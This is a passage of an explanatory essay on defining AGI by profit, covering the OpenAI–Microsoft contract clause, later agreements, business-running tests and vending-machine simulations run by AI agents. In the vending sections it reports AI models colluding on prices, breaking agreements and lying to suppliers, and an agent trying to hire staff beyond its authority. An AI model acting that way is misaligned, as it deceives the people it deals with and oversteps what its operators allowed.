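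OpenAI and Microsoft could agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it meets the condition, because they could differ over competition and over how far ahead the forecast may look. The passage from The Information mentions no time limit. Without one, a modest product that made $1 billion in profit a year for a century would qualify, so a workable condition needs a period of years or some rule for discounting distant profits.

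The phrase "profits to which investors are entitled" could mean the investors' share of OpenAI's profits or the total OpenAI must earn to pay that share. If investors received half of OpenAI's profits until they reached their limits, OpenAI would need to earn $200 billion to pay them $100 billion. A careful contract would specify which amount counts.

The ban on unreasonable objections limited Microsoft's power to less than a veto. Microsoft could presumably have objected to a forecast that ignored the cost of computing or assumed that no rival would appear, but it could not have refused every claim because agreeing would cost it money. A court might still have had to decide which objections were reasonable, but that would have been easier than deciding whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work.

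### Two misreadings of the clause

The $100 billion is a cumulative total, though it is often mistaken for a yearly profit. The Information refers to "total" profits, and the limits in the court order apply to everything Microsoft could receive over the life of each investment. A system that could earn $10 billion a year for ten years would reach that total, but it would fall 90% short of a yearly target of $100 billion.

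The profit condition did not replace the charter's definition of AGI. Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*, suggests that it did by writing that the companies agreed AGI would be achieved "once" OpenAI had a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The Information had written "only when", which makes the profits a requirement, whereas "once" makes them enough by themselves.

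The 2023 condition supplemented the definition from 2019, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. A program that only traded shares could meet the profit condition by earning $100 billion, but it would not meet the charter's definition, because trading shares is a small part of the work people do. A system that outperformed people at nearly every job would meet the charter's definition, but if five rivals gave equally good systems away, OpenAI would struggle to show that it could earn $100 billion from its own. If the contract required both conditions, as the words "only when" suggest, neither system would have been enough to end Microsoft's rights.

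Calling the sum "OpenAI's definition of AGI" also confuses a contract term with a view about intelligence. Two companies can agree to treat something as AGI for the purpose of ending a licence without believing that profit makes a machine intelligent. Contracts often define terms this way. For example, a building contract may treat a house as finished on the day an inspector signs a certificate, although everyone involved knows that the signature isn't what finished it.

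### What each company gained and risked

The original clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it the most powerful technology OpenAI might build. In a May 2023 text message that The Verge lists among the exhibits, Musk wrote that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The clause was OpenAI's main contractual protection against that outcome. It also gave OpenAI leverage in any later negotiation, because the board could threaten to end rights that Microsoft relied on for products such as its Copilot assistants.

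Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by January 2023. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI the next year, using a phrase that nobody had defined precisely, Microsoft could have lost access to new models long before it had recovered its investment. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says "bye". The investors in the joke are paid, but under the charter's definition alone, the board could have ended the licence before OpenAI had any means of paying its investors.

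The profit condition closed much of that gap. OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights only with a system capable of earning everything OpenAI owed its early investors, so the sum matched the loss Microsoft wanted to avoid. For this reason, a lawyer for Microsoft would have preferred this condition to an arbitrary round number or a test of mental ability, which a machine could pass without earning the investors anything.

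A lawyer would also want a number because courts already have ways to settle disputes over profits. When a firm loses business because of a broken contract, judges hear accountants argue about the profits it would have made, and they choose between competing forecasts. Courts have no comparable practice for deciding whether a machine is "highly autonomous", or whether "most" work means most jobs or most pay. The parties could still disagree about whether the profit condition had been met, but expert witnesses have established methods for estimating profits.

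Microsoft still carried some risk. A system could be capable of earning $100 billion before investors had received that money, and OpenAI was under no obligation to make a profit. Microsoft could therefore have lost its rights to new technology and then waited years for its full return, or never received all of it.

By accepting the profit condition, OpenAI gave up some of its freedom to act alone. It might have built a system that its board sincerely regarded as AGI and as too dangerous to license, but that had no obvious way to make $100 billion. For example, the system might have been very good at designing weapons, a service OpenAI might have refused to sell. The board would then have had difficulty withholding the system from Microsoft on the ground that it was AGI. The condition protected Microsoft's investment better than it protected the public, although protecting the public had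 been part of the reason for excluding AGI from the licence.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that took the final decision away from its board. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement does not specify who would appoint the experts, how many there would be or what evidence they would examine.

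The panel of independent experts reduced the conflict of interest that Aguilera Briones sees in letting OpenAI judge its own progress. Microsoft, which could object to a claim of sufficient AGI, had as strong an interest in the answer as OpenAI did. The experts would have had less at stake, but they would still have had to interpret the charter's ambiguities, which expertise in AI does not resolve.

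The same agreement made a declaration far less costly for Microsoft. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The board's old power to cut Microsoft off from new models had gone. Some things still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, and its Azure cloud service's rights to OpenAI's programming interface, were exclusive only until AGI.
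- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

The research methods included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. They excluded model architecture, trained weights and the code for running and adjusting a model, and Microsoft kept its rights to those in any case.

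OpenAI now had a direct financial reason to declare AGI, because verification would end its revenue-share payments. But on a literal reading of the agreement, a declaration would also have freed Microsoft, a competitor, to build larger systems with OpenAI's methods. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft built for this purpose using OpenAI's technology would be subject to limits based on the computing power used.

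The reorganisation also removed the financial basis of the $100 billion figure. Microsoft now held about 27% of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth roughly $135 billion with no fixed maximum return. If the companies kept the sufficient-AGI condition in its old form, they were measuring AI against profit limits that no longer determined what Microsoft could receive. They could have solved this by writing the old sum into the new contract, but the announcement mentions neither the sum nor the condition.

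### The unchanged definition and the new terms of 2026

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people about their relationship. They wrote that nothing announced that day changed the terms they had described in October. In a line that Willison quotes, they added that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

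The statement confirmed that a definition was still in force but did not quote it or mention the profit condition, and the public had not yet seen the 2019 contract. The statement is therefore good evidence that the companies had not replaced their definition since October, but it is weak evidence of what that definition was and does not show that AGI "still means $100 billion".

Two months later, in an agreement of 27 April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, but only up to a maximum total. The payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

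These terms gave each company part of what it might have wanted from a dispute over AGI, without either having to prove whether OpenAI had built it. Verified AGI would have ended both Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI instead negotiated an end to the exclusivity, and Microsoft secured the payments through 2030, up to the agreed maximum, whatever OpenAI builds.

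Reports that the AGI clause has ended are partly inference. Willison concludes that the clause is dead from the phrase about technology progress, but qualifies this with "as far as I can tell". Field's (2026) headline, *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, states the conclusion as fact. The published terms directly support a narrower claim, that AGI no longer affects the revenue payments. None of the terms Willison quotes repeals the definition, dissolves the panel or mentions the research methods.

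It is still reasonable to conclude that large sums no longer depend on a declaration of AGI, though one might have some small contractual effect. The exclusive licence and the payments both depended on AGI in October 2025, but the exclusive licence has since ended and the payments now have a fixed end date. If the provision on research methods survives, it matters only until the end of 2030, when Microsoft's rights to those methods expire anyway.

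### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may also contain an AGI condition. Amazon made $35 billion of it conditional, and press reports named AGI as a trigger. The milestone is redacted in the filing that discloses the arrangement, so readers cannot use the filing to check those reports.

If the reports are right, reaching Amazon's milestone would release $35 billion in funding to OpenAI, whereas a declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights. Amazon would therefore want a test strict enough to prevent an early claim. A sensible contract would name a judge other than OpenAI or set a milestone that outsiders could verify, such as a sum in audited accounts.

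The redaction also hides what "AGI" would mean in this contract. Amazon and OpenAI could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, a profit threshold, a score on technical tests or something else, and each would make the $35 billion depend on a different event. The press account of Microsoft's $100 billion condition became much more credible when a court published limits that added up to $92 billion. No comparable figures support the account of Amazon's milestone, so it is a reported AGI condition, not a second example of AGI defined by profit.

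## Building and running a profitable company as the test

OpenAI could have met the profit condition in its Microsoft contract with evidence of what a system was able to earn. Two other proposals require an AI to build a business. Suleyman's test requires it to make $1 million, but he doesn't count passing as AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman would count an AI as AGI if it built a company worth more than $1 billion.

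### Suleyman's $1 million test

Suleyman would give an AI $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. A person would still approve the work at various points, open a bank account and sign documents.

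Suleyman asks for "minimal oversight" but sets no limit on how often the person may refuse approval. This could matter a good deal, because if the AI proposes twenty products and the person turns down the fifteen worst, the person has done part of a shopkeeper's job.

Suleyman's test is meant to show what a machine can do, not whether it is intelligent "as such", and he does not offer it as a definition of AGI. A system that passed would have what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI. He thinks a pass would show that semi-autonomous AIs could handle vast portions of business activity, with a small team of people checking their work. He also expects such systems to be able to run infrastructure and help win elections. Success with one online shop is limited evidence for these broader abilities, since a system could be good at choosing and advertising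 products without knowing how to run a power grid.

In July 2023, Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away. He also called for a conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system.

### Fridman's definition and Huang's answer

Fridman put his definition of AGI to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in an interview released on 22 March 2026. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he described an AI system able to "essentially do your job", meaning that it could "start, grow, and run a successful technology company" worth more than a billion dollars. It would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, manage, and build a team of "some agents, some humans". Fridman called this a "ridiculous definition perhaps" and asked whether such a system was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away.

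"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI system could really run such a company, Huang said only that it was "possible", and pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever". He suggested that an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source platform, might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and that the business might close soon after. He thought most websites of the early internet era were no more sophisticated than what an agent could make today. He did not name any company that an AI had built.

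A little later, Huang said that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". This makes his answer to Fridman hard to accept as it stands. In his view, the agents could meet the part of the definition about a billion dollars, but not the part about doing his job, which is to run Nvidia.

### What changes when the company need not last

A company that lasts has to replace products that stop selling, respond when rivals copy it, keep good staff and honour agreements it made a year ago. A company whose only app is popular for two months can avoid most of this. If the test doesn't require the company to last, an AI could pass by finding one hit and collecting the money, with little need to show that it can do the "run" part of "start, grow, and run".

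TechSpot (2026) described Huang's version as "a momentary commercial threshold". Such a company's value would also depend on investors' expectations. If two billion people paid 50 cents each, the app would take in $1 billion, but a buyer who knew the app was about to close would pay only for the company's remaining cash and any profit still to come. Once the owners had withdrawn the money, the company could be worth $1 billion only while investors wrongly expected its success to continue.

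Requiring the company to survive for, say, five years would fix this, but it would delay the result by as long. By then the system that founded the company would be obsolete, and the owners would probably have replaced it several times. The test would have to specify whether a company that changed its AI every few months still counted as the work of one system.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that few AI researchers agree with Fridman's definition. The definition is more specific than most because it includes a sum of money. It is also narrower, because a successful business might not need the full range of human mental skills. For example, a founder can do well with a poor memory for faces or no sense of direction.

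In moocow1452's thread *Nvidia CEO declares AI could start, grow, and run a successful technology company*, on the forum Tildes, another critic, papasquat, asked where the billion-dollar companies started by AI agents were, since the market ought to be full of them if the technology were ready. The objection does not quite refute Huang, who claimed only that an agent could build such a company. But agents are cheap to run and the potential profit is enormous, so many people have reason to try, and the longer they try without success, the less plausible the claim becomes.

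### Valuation, revenue and profit as pass marks

Fridman's $1 billion figure is a valuation, the price of the whole company. For a private company, people usually work it out from the latest sale of shares. If an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a company, its valuation is $1 billion, even if it has never had any revenue. An AI that was good at persuading investors could therefore pass the test without finding any customers, unless the word "successful" rules this out.

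Huang's example of the 50-cent app is about revenue. Revenue is harder to get from talk alone, but a company can raise it by selling below cost. Suleyman's word "make" could mean either revenue or profit. If the AI buys goods for $95 and sells them for $100, it could take in $1 million by turning over its $100,000 of stock about ten times, but it would keep only about $50,000. To make $1 million in profit, it would have to turn $100,000 into $1.1 million within a few months, which is far harder and would be an extraordinary result for a human trader. Profit is the hardest of the three measures to meet, but that does not settle how well it reflects ability.

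### One founder or no staff

Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports that Altman has a betting pool with friends. They first bet on when someone would start a one-person billion-dollar company. They later switched to betting on when the first billion-dollar company run by AI agents, with no people, would appear. Altman said the technology could not yet do this and that it would probably take years.

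A company with one founder and a company with no staff show different things. A lone founder might have the idea, choose the market, win over the first customers and use AI for the programming and bookkeeping. Such a company would show how much one talented person can do with AI, but it might fail within a week if the founder left. In a company with no staff, the AI has to do the founder's work too.

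The number of employees can also understate how many people do a company's work. A company with one employee could pay other firms to make its products, ship them and answer customers' calls, and hundreds of people might do that work. To check a claim about a one-person billion-dollar company, someone would need to know how many contractors it uses, who makes its main decisions, and whether the billion is a valuation or a year's sales. Fridman's definition avoids the problem by allowing human workers, but it doesn't limit how much of the thinking they may do.

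### Simulated vending machines

Most attempts to test AI in business have been much smaller. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, released *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which a language model runs a single vending machine. It is meant to measure long-term coherence, or whether a model can keep doing a job sensibly over a long period. Each task is very simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated as the run went on.

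*Andon Labs lance Pion*, an account of the company's experiments, says that every model failed when the simulation launched in late 2024. The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically impossible. By May 2025, the newer Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline.

A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds products by searching the internet, negotiates with suppliers by email and gets no help from a user. If it misses ten days' fees, it goes bankrupt. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, before the year ended. Some suppliers ask unreasonable prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers want refunds. The score is the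 final bank balance, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the published figure is an average of five runs.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulation in which three models operated competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. The article calls the $11,182 profit, but a balance also includes any money the model started with. The figure is also hard to compare with scores from models that ran a machine alone, because these models were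 competing.

How a model makes its money matters in any test that uses money as the pass mark. Real companies that agree on minimum prices can face prosecution, and suppliers stop dealing with customers who lie to them. A simulation that ends after a year and scores only the balance rewards a model for behaviour that might ruin a company in its second year.

### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried the same business with real goods in 2025. Working with Andon Labs, it had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a messaging service. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, posed as the wholesaler.

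Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. It also claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nearly two years after Suleyman's prediction, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop.

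Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. Newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and it expanded to include machines in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

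Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic suspects the profits may have come despite the chief executive.

Some of the improvement may have come from the customers, since the shop's profit depended partly on how determined they were to cheat it. After months of pressing Claudius for bargains, Anthropic's employees began to tire of it. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers, they manipulated the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

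People also kept Claudius from making several expensive mistakes. Claudius and the AI chief executive were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Claudius, which had no authority to employ people, also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", for physical work and for getting out of trouble. Suleyman allows a person to approve decisions, but repeatedly rescuing the business goes beyond approving its decisions.

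### A real shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Luna was given a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 in the bank, a debit card and an instruction to turn a profit. Luna, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors and painters, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. It started with the same amount as in Suleyman's test, but it had to pay for premises and staff, costs an online shop can largely avoid.

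According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted on Slashdot. Five months' rent would be $37,500, nearly all of the fall, if it was paid from Luna's budget. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and thought the stock looked like a pile of joke presents.

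The shop's early sales were also a poor guide to its future. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the shop's name from its second week, concedes that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, which "won't sustain a three-year lease". An AI-run shop can attract attention because it is unusual, but it would lose that advantage if a thousand such shops opened.

Luna's lapses in managing its staff show why durability is worth testing, since a two-month test might have missed them. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed the worker only after being reminded of its policy. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory,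 and that people then reviewed and carried out its recommendation. In July, when Luna ran on the newer Claude Fable 5, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' founder, Lukas Petersson, describes businesses like this as having no human decision-makers, though people still do the physical work. That description may overstate the AI's role, because Andon Labs formally employs the workers and can overrule the AI, Luna. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

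Another agent, Mona, had similar trouble running a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

In September 2026 Andon Labs began to offer Pion, the platform behind these businesses, to other companies. iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that the businesses already running on it were still losing money. These results cast doubt on Huang's claim but don't settle it, because a shop with rent and wages is harder to make profitable than a simple app. They are also relevant to the part of Fridman's definition that Huang set aside, which is running a company after it has opened.

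### Luck and the number of attempts

Suppose that 10,000 agents each start a company and one succeeds. If every agent had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected number of successes was one, and the chance of at least one was 63%. The winner may therefore be no better than the others. If all 10,000 were copies of the same model, the trial would show that the model succeeds roughly once in 10,000 attempts, but would give little information about the winner.

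The result is more informative if the agents differ. Suppose ten of them are skilled and each have a 10% chance of succeeding, while the other 9,990 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. On average, each group produces about one success, so a winner is about 50% likely to be skilled, up from 0.1% before the trial. If the same agent then starts a second company without benefiting from the money or fame of the first, and succeeds again, the probability rises to about 99.9%.

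The failures also cost money. If each agent started with Suleyman's $100,000, the 10,000 attempts would cost $1 billion. A single company worth $1 billion would only match that total, and a single profit of $1 million would recover almost none of it. Someone who saw only the winner's accounts would think the agents were excellent at business.

Huang's example depends on this sort of luck. He said he couldn't have predicted any of the internet companies that suddenly became popular, and he expects some agent's app to become an instant success in the same way. He may well be right, because if enough people launch enough apps, one may take off. An AI would then have built a billion-dollar company, even though nobody could rely on an AI to do so.

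Human founders often fail too, so a low success rate alone does not show that an AI is worse than a person. A fair trial would give people and agents the same money and time, fix the number of attempts in advance and report every result. Vending-Bench 2 partly meets this standard by averaging five runs, but an average can hide luck. Five runs average $10,000 whether they all end with $10,000 or one ends with $50,000 and the rest with nothing.

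*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, also points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some recent tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. This could show whether a shop made money because its agent compared suppliers and raised prices when stock ran low, or because it sold out of cold drinks during a heatwave.

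## Whether earnings measure capability

Treating a $100 billion profit as a sign of AGI depends on an argument with three premises:

- Only a broadly capable system could earn so much.
- The earnings are due to the system and not to the firm around it.
- Profit tracks the value of the work the system does.

If all three are true, a system that earns $100 billion must do a lot of valuable work of many kinds, which is close to what OpenAI's charter means by AGI. For the definition to work, the converse must also be true, that a system with general ability would earn that much. Otherwise the definition would exclude some systems that are AGI.

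### What oil and advertising earn

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had net income of $93.4 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $132.2 billion. The sum in OpenAI's contract was a running total, so at those rates Alphabet would reach it in about nine months and Aramco in about thirteen.

Aramco earns this money largely because it controls a huge amount of oil that is cheap to extract. Its profit also changes for reasons unrelated to ability. Offshore Technology's *Aramco Q4 2025 net income falls* gives a net income of $106.2 billion for 2024, about $13 billion more than in 2025. If the threshold were $100 billion in a single year, Aramco would have passed in 2024 and failed in 2025, though nothing suggests its staff or machinery became less capable. It would have passed in both years on "adjusted" net income, the figure Aramco puts first in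 its own announcement, which was $104.7 billion for 2025.

Alphabet's case is closer to AI because much of its income comes from software that answers questions and selects advertisements. *Pathways to AGI* points out that Google's search engine has been better than any person at recalling facts for at least a decade, yet nobody has called it AGI. Software like this can make large profits from a narrow skill if enough people use it. A system that made one cent of profit from a single small task, and did the task ten trillion times, would earn $100 billion. So would a system that did a thousand different jobs and earned $100 million from each. The second system would be far more general, but someone who saw only the total could not tell them apart. A breakdown of the profit by type of work would be much better evidence of generality.

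A defender of the argument could reply that oil and search companies employ many people, all of whom have general intelligence. Perhaps no business earns $100 billion without general intelligence somewhere in it. This is a fair point, but it supports the argument only if the general intelligence belongs to the AI rather than the staff.

### Separating the model from the firm

Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 shows that many things can contribute to a company's profit. Google pays browser providers, mobile carriers and device makers to give people access to its search engine, and an equally good engine without those arrangements would earn less. Nearly a fifth of Alphabet's profit before tax, $29.8 billion, came from "other income" rather than from selling products. This category consists mainly of interest, currency movements and gains or losses on investments.

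AI companies depend on distribution too. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud partners, and that Anthropic pays them about 16% of that revenue. OpenAI sells much of its technology through ChatGPT, which has about 100 million paying customers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), paying customers are 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which implies well over a billion weekly users. OpenAI has begun to sell advertising to that audience. An unknown company with an equally good chatbot would earn little from advertising because it would have few users.

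Dividing a profit among its causes is difficult even with perfect information. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year from its own AI model and a famous brand. Without the model, it could resell another company's model under its brand and earn $2 billion. Without the brand, it would earn $1 billion. Losing the model would therefore cost the firm $8 billion and losing the brand would cost it $9 billion, which adds up to $17 billion, more than the firm earns.

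The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles such cases by adding the contributors in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. The model adds $1 billion if it comes first and $8 billion if it comes second, an average of $4.5 billion. The brand adds $2 billion or $9 billion, an average of $5.5 billion. These shares add up to the full $10 billion, but the calculation requires figures for what the brand and the model would each earn alone, which no firm's accounts contain. Including staff, customer data and distribution would mean guessing the earnings of many more combinations.

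*Pathways to AGI* raises the same difficulty about OpenAI's contract. It asks how an AGI would "generate" the profit, and whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value. The paper argues that if profit just means a product's income minus its costs, the threshold only sets how long Microsoft can benefit from OpenAI's work. Based on revenue from Microsoft's Copilot assistants, it suggests this might be about ten years. That estimate is rough, but the reasoning is sound for any threshold with no time limit.

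If an AI ran a company with no staff, it would be easier to credit the AI with the profit. The shops that AI has run so far have needed a lot of human help, and their sales are tiny compared with $100 billion.

### How much of an innovation's value its makers keep

The premise that profit tracks value conflicts with research by the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he estimated "Schumpeterian profits", which firms make by keeping some of the returns from their innovations, for American businesses outside farming and for major industries. He concluded that innovators capture only a minuscule fraction of what technological advances are worth to society. In a 2004 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, he estimated the share at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. Most of the rest goes to customers as consumer surplus.

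If the makers of an innovation keep 2.2% of its value to society, one worth $100 billion to society would earn them $2.2 billion, and one that earned them $100 billion would be worth about $4.5 trillion. The second figure might seem to support the argument from profit, because a system with very high earnings would have done even more good than its accounts show.

But 2.2% is an average over a whole economy and half a century, and individual innovations can differ widely from it. Suppose two AI systems each create $1 trillion of value. The maker of the first has strong patents and keeps 10% as profit, or $100 billion. Rivals copy the second within months, so its maker keeps only 1%, or $10 billion. Only the first system reaches the threshold, although both created equal value. To infer value from profit, we would need to know how well each maker could keep out competitors.

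Profit can also grow without a firm creating more value. One that buys its only competitor and doubles its prices may earn much more from the same product, while its customers are worse off.

### Whether a general system would earn the money

Competition is an even bigger problem for the converse claim, that a highly capable model will earn large profits. Suppose a model does a job worth $1,000 to a customer and costs the seller $10 to run. If only one company sells the work and charges $500, it makes $490 on each job. If a second company then releases an identical model, it can attract every customer by charging $450. The first company can respond with $400, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price is close to $10.

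| For each job | One seller | Two identical sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | about $10 |
| Seller's profit | $490 | about $0 |
| Customer's gain | $500 | about $990 |
| Total gain | $990 | about $990 |

The model does the same work and produces the same total gain in both cases. Competition only moves the seller's share to the customer. The sole seller would earn $100 billion after about 204 million jobs, but two sellers charging $10 would never earn it.

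Nordhaus's title refers to this kind of mistake. An alchemist who learned to turn common metals into gold might expect to become immensely rich, but Buteau explains in a summary that the gold would soon become as common and cheap as the metals it came from. Buteau adds that information is cheap to imitate and distribute, so profits from innovation don't last as long in an economy that depends on information. This is relevant to AI models, which are expensive to develop but can be cheap to copy.

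Real prices do not always fall as far as in the example. Customers may have long contracts or dislike switching, and two sellers short of computing power can both charge high prices because neither can serve everyone. A company could also earn the $100 billion before a rival appears. If the sole seller does 150 million jobs a year, it earns $73.5 billion a year and passes $100 billion after about 16 months. If the rival arrives after 12 months, the total stops at $73.5 billion. A generally capable system might well earn $100 billion, but only if its maker sold it and stayed far enough ahead of competitors.

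The example also leaves out the cost of developing the model. At a price of $10, neither company recovers any of that cost, so both could lose billions on an extremely capable product.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI's accounts show how far money and capability can diverge. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). People familiar with its finances told The Information that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. They said it also expects to spend more cash than it takes in, by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) notes that the expected cash shortfall for 2026 is about 80% higher than OpenAI had previously forecast.

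Reuters and PYMNTS give figures for two quarters of 2026:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's revenue rose by about half while its loss grew by 8%, so it lost more money in total but less per dollar of sales.

OpenAI's models improved during the same year. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the newer model is its first public release to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The threshold comes from OpenAI's safety framework, and OpenAI made the assessment itself.

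*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited documents that OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, nearly eight times as much as in 2024. If profit measured capability, the models it sold in 2025 would rank below those it sold in 2024. Revenue moved in the same direction as capability, but it also depends on how many people subscribe and how much they pay, so revenue growth of 250% in a year does not mean that the models became three and a half times as capable.

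OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was about 24 times as large, at $13.5 billion including shares given to staff, according to the Financial Times, which Dina cites. The gap reflects large differences in customers and spending, and it would be a poor way to estimate how much better one company's models are.

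### How the choice of figure changes the result

TechSpot put OpenAI's 2025 loss at $21 billion, not $38.5 billion. Subtracting revenue of about $13 billion from the $34 billion of spending in Zitron's headline also leaves roughly $21 billion. The $38.5 billion figure must therefore include charges outside that spending.

Anthropic's accounts show an even wider gap between net and operating losses. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* cites a leaked prospectus that gives a net loss of $42 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. According to Dina, however, Anthropic's operating losses over its whole history total less than the $13.5 billion OpenAI lost in one quarter. If both reports are right, more than $28 billion of Anthropic's 2025 net loss did not come from running its business. A threshold based on net income would include that amount, even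 though it is almost no evidence of what the Claude models can do.

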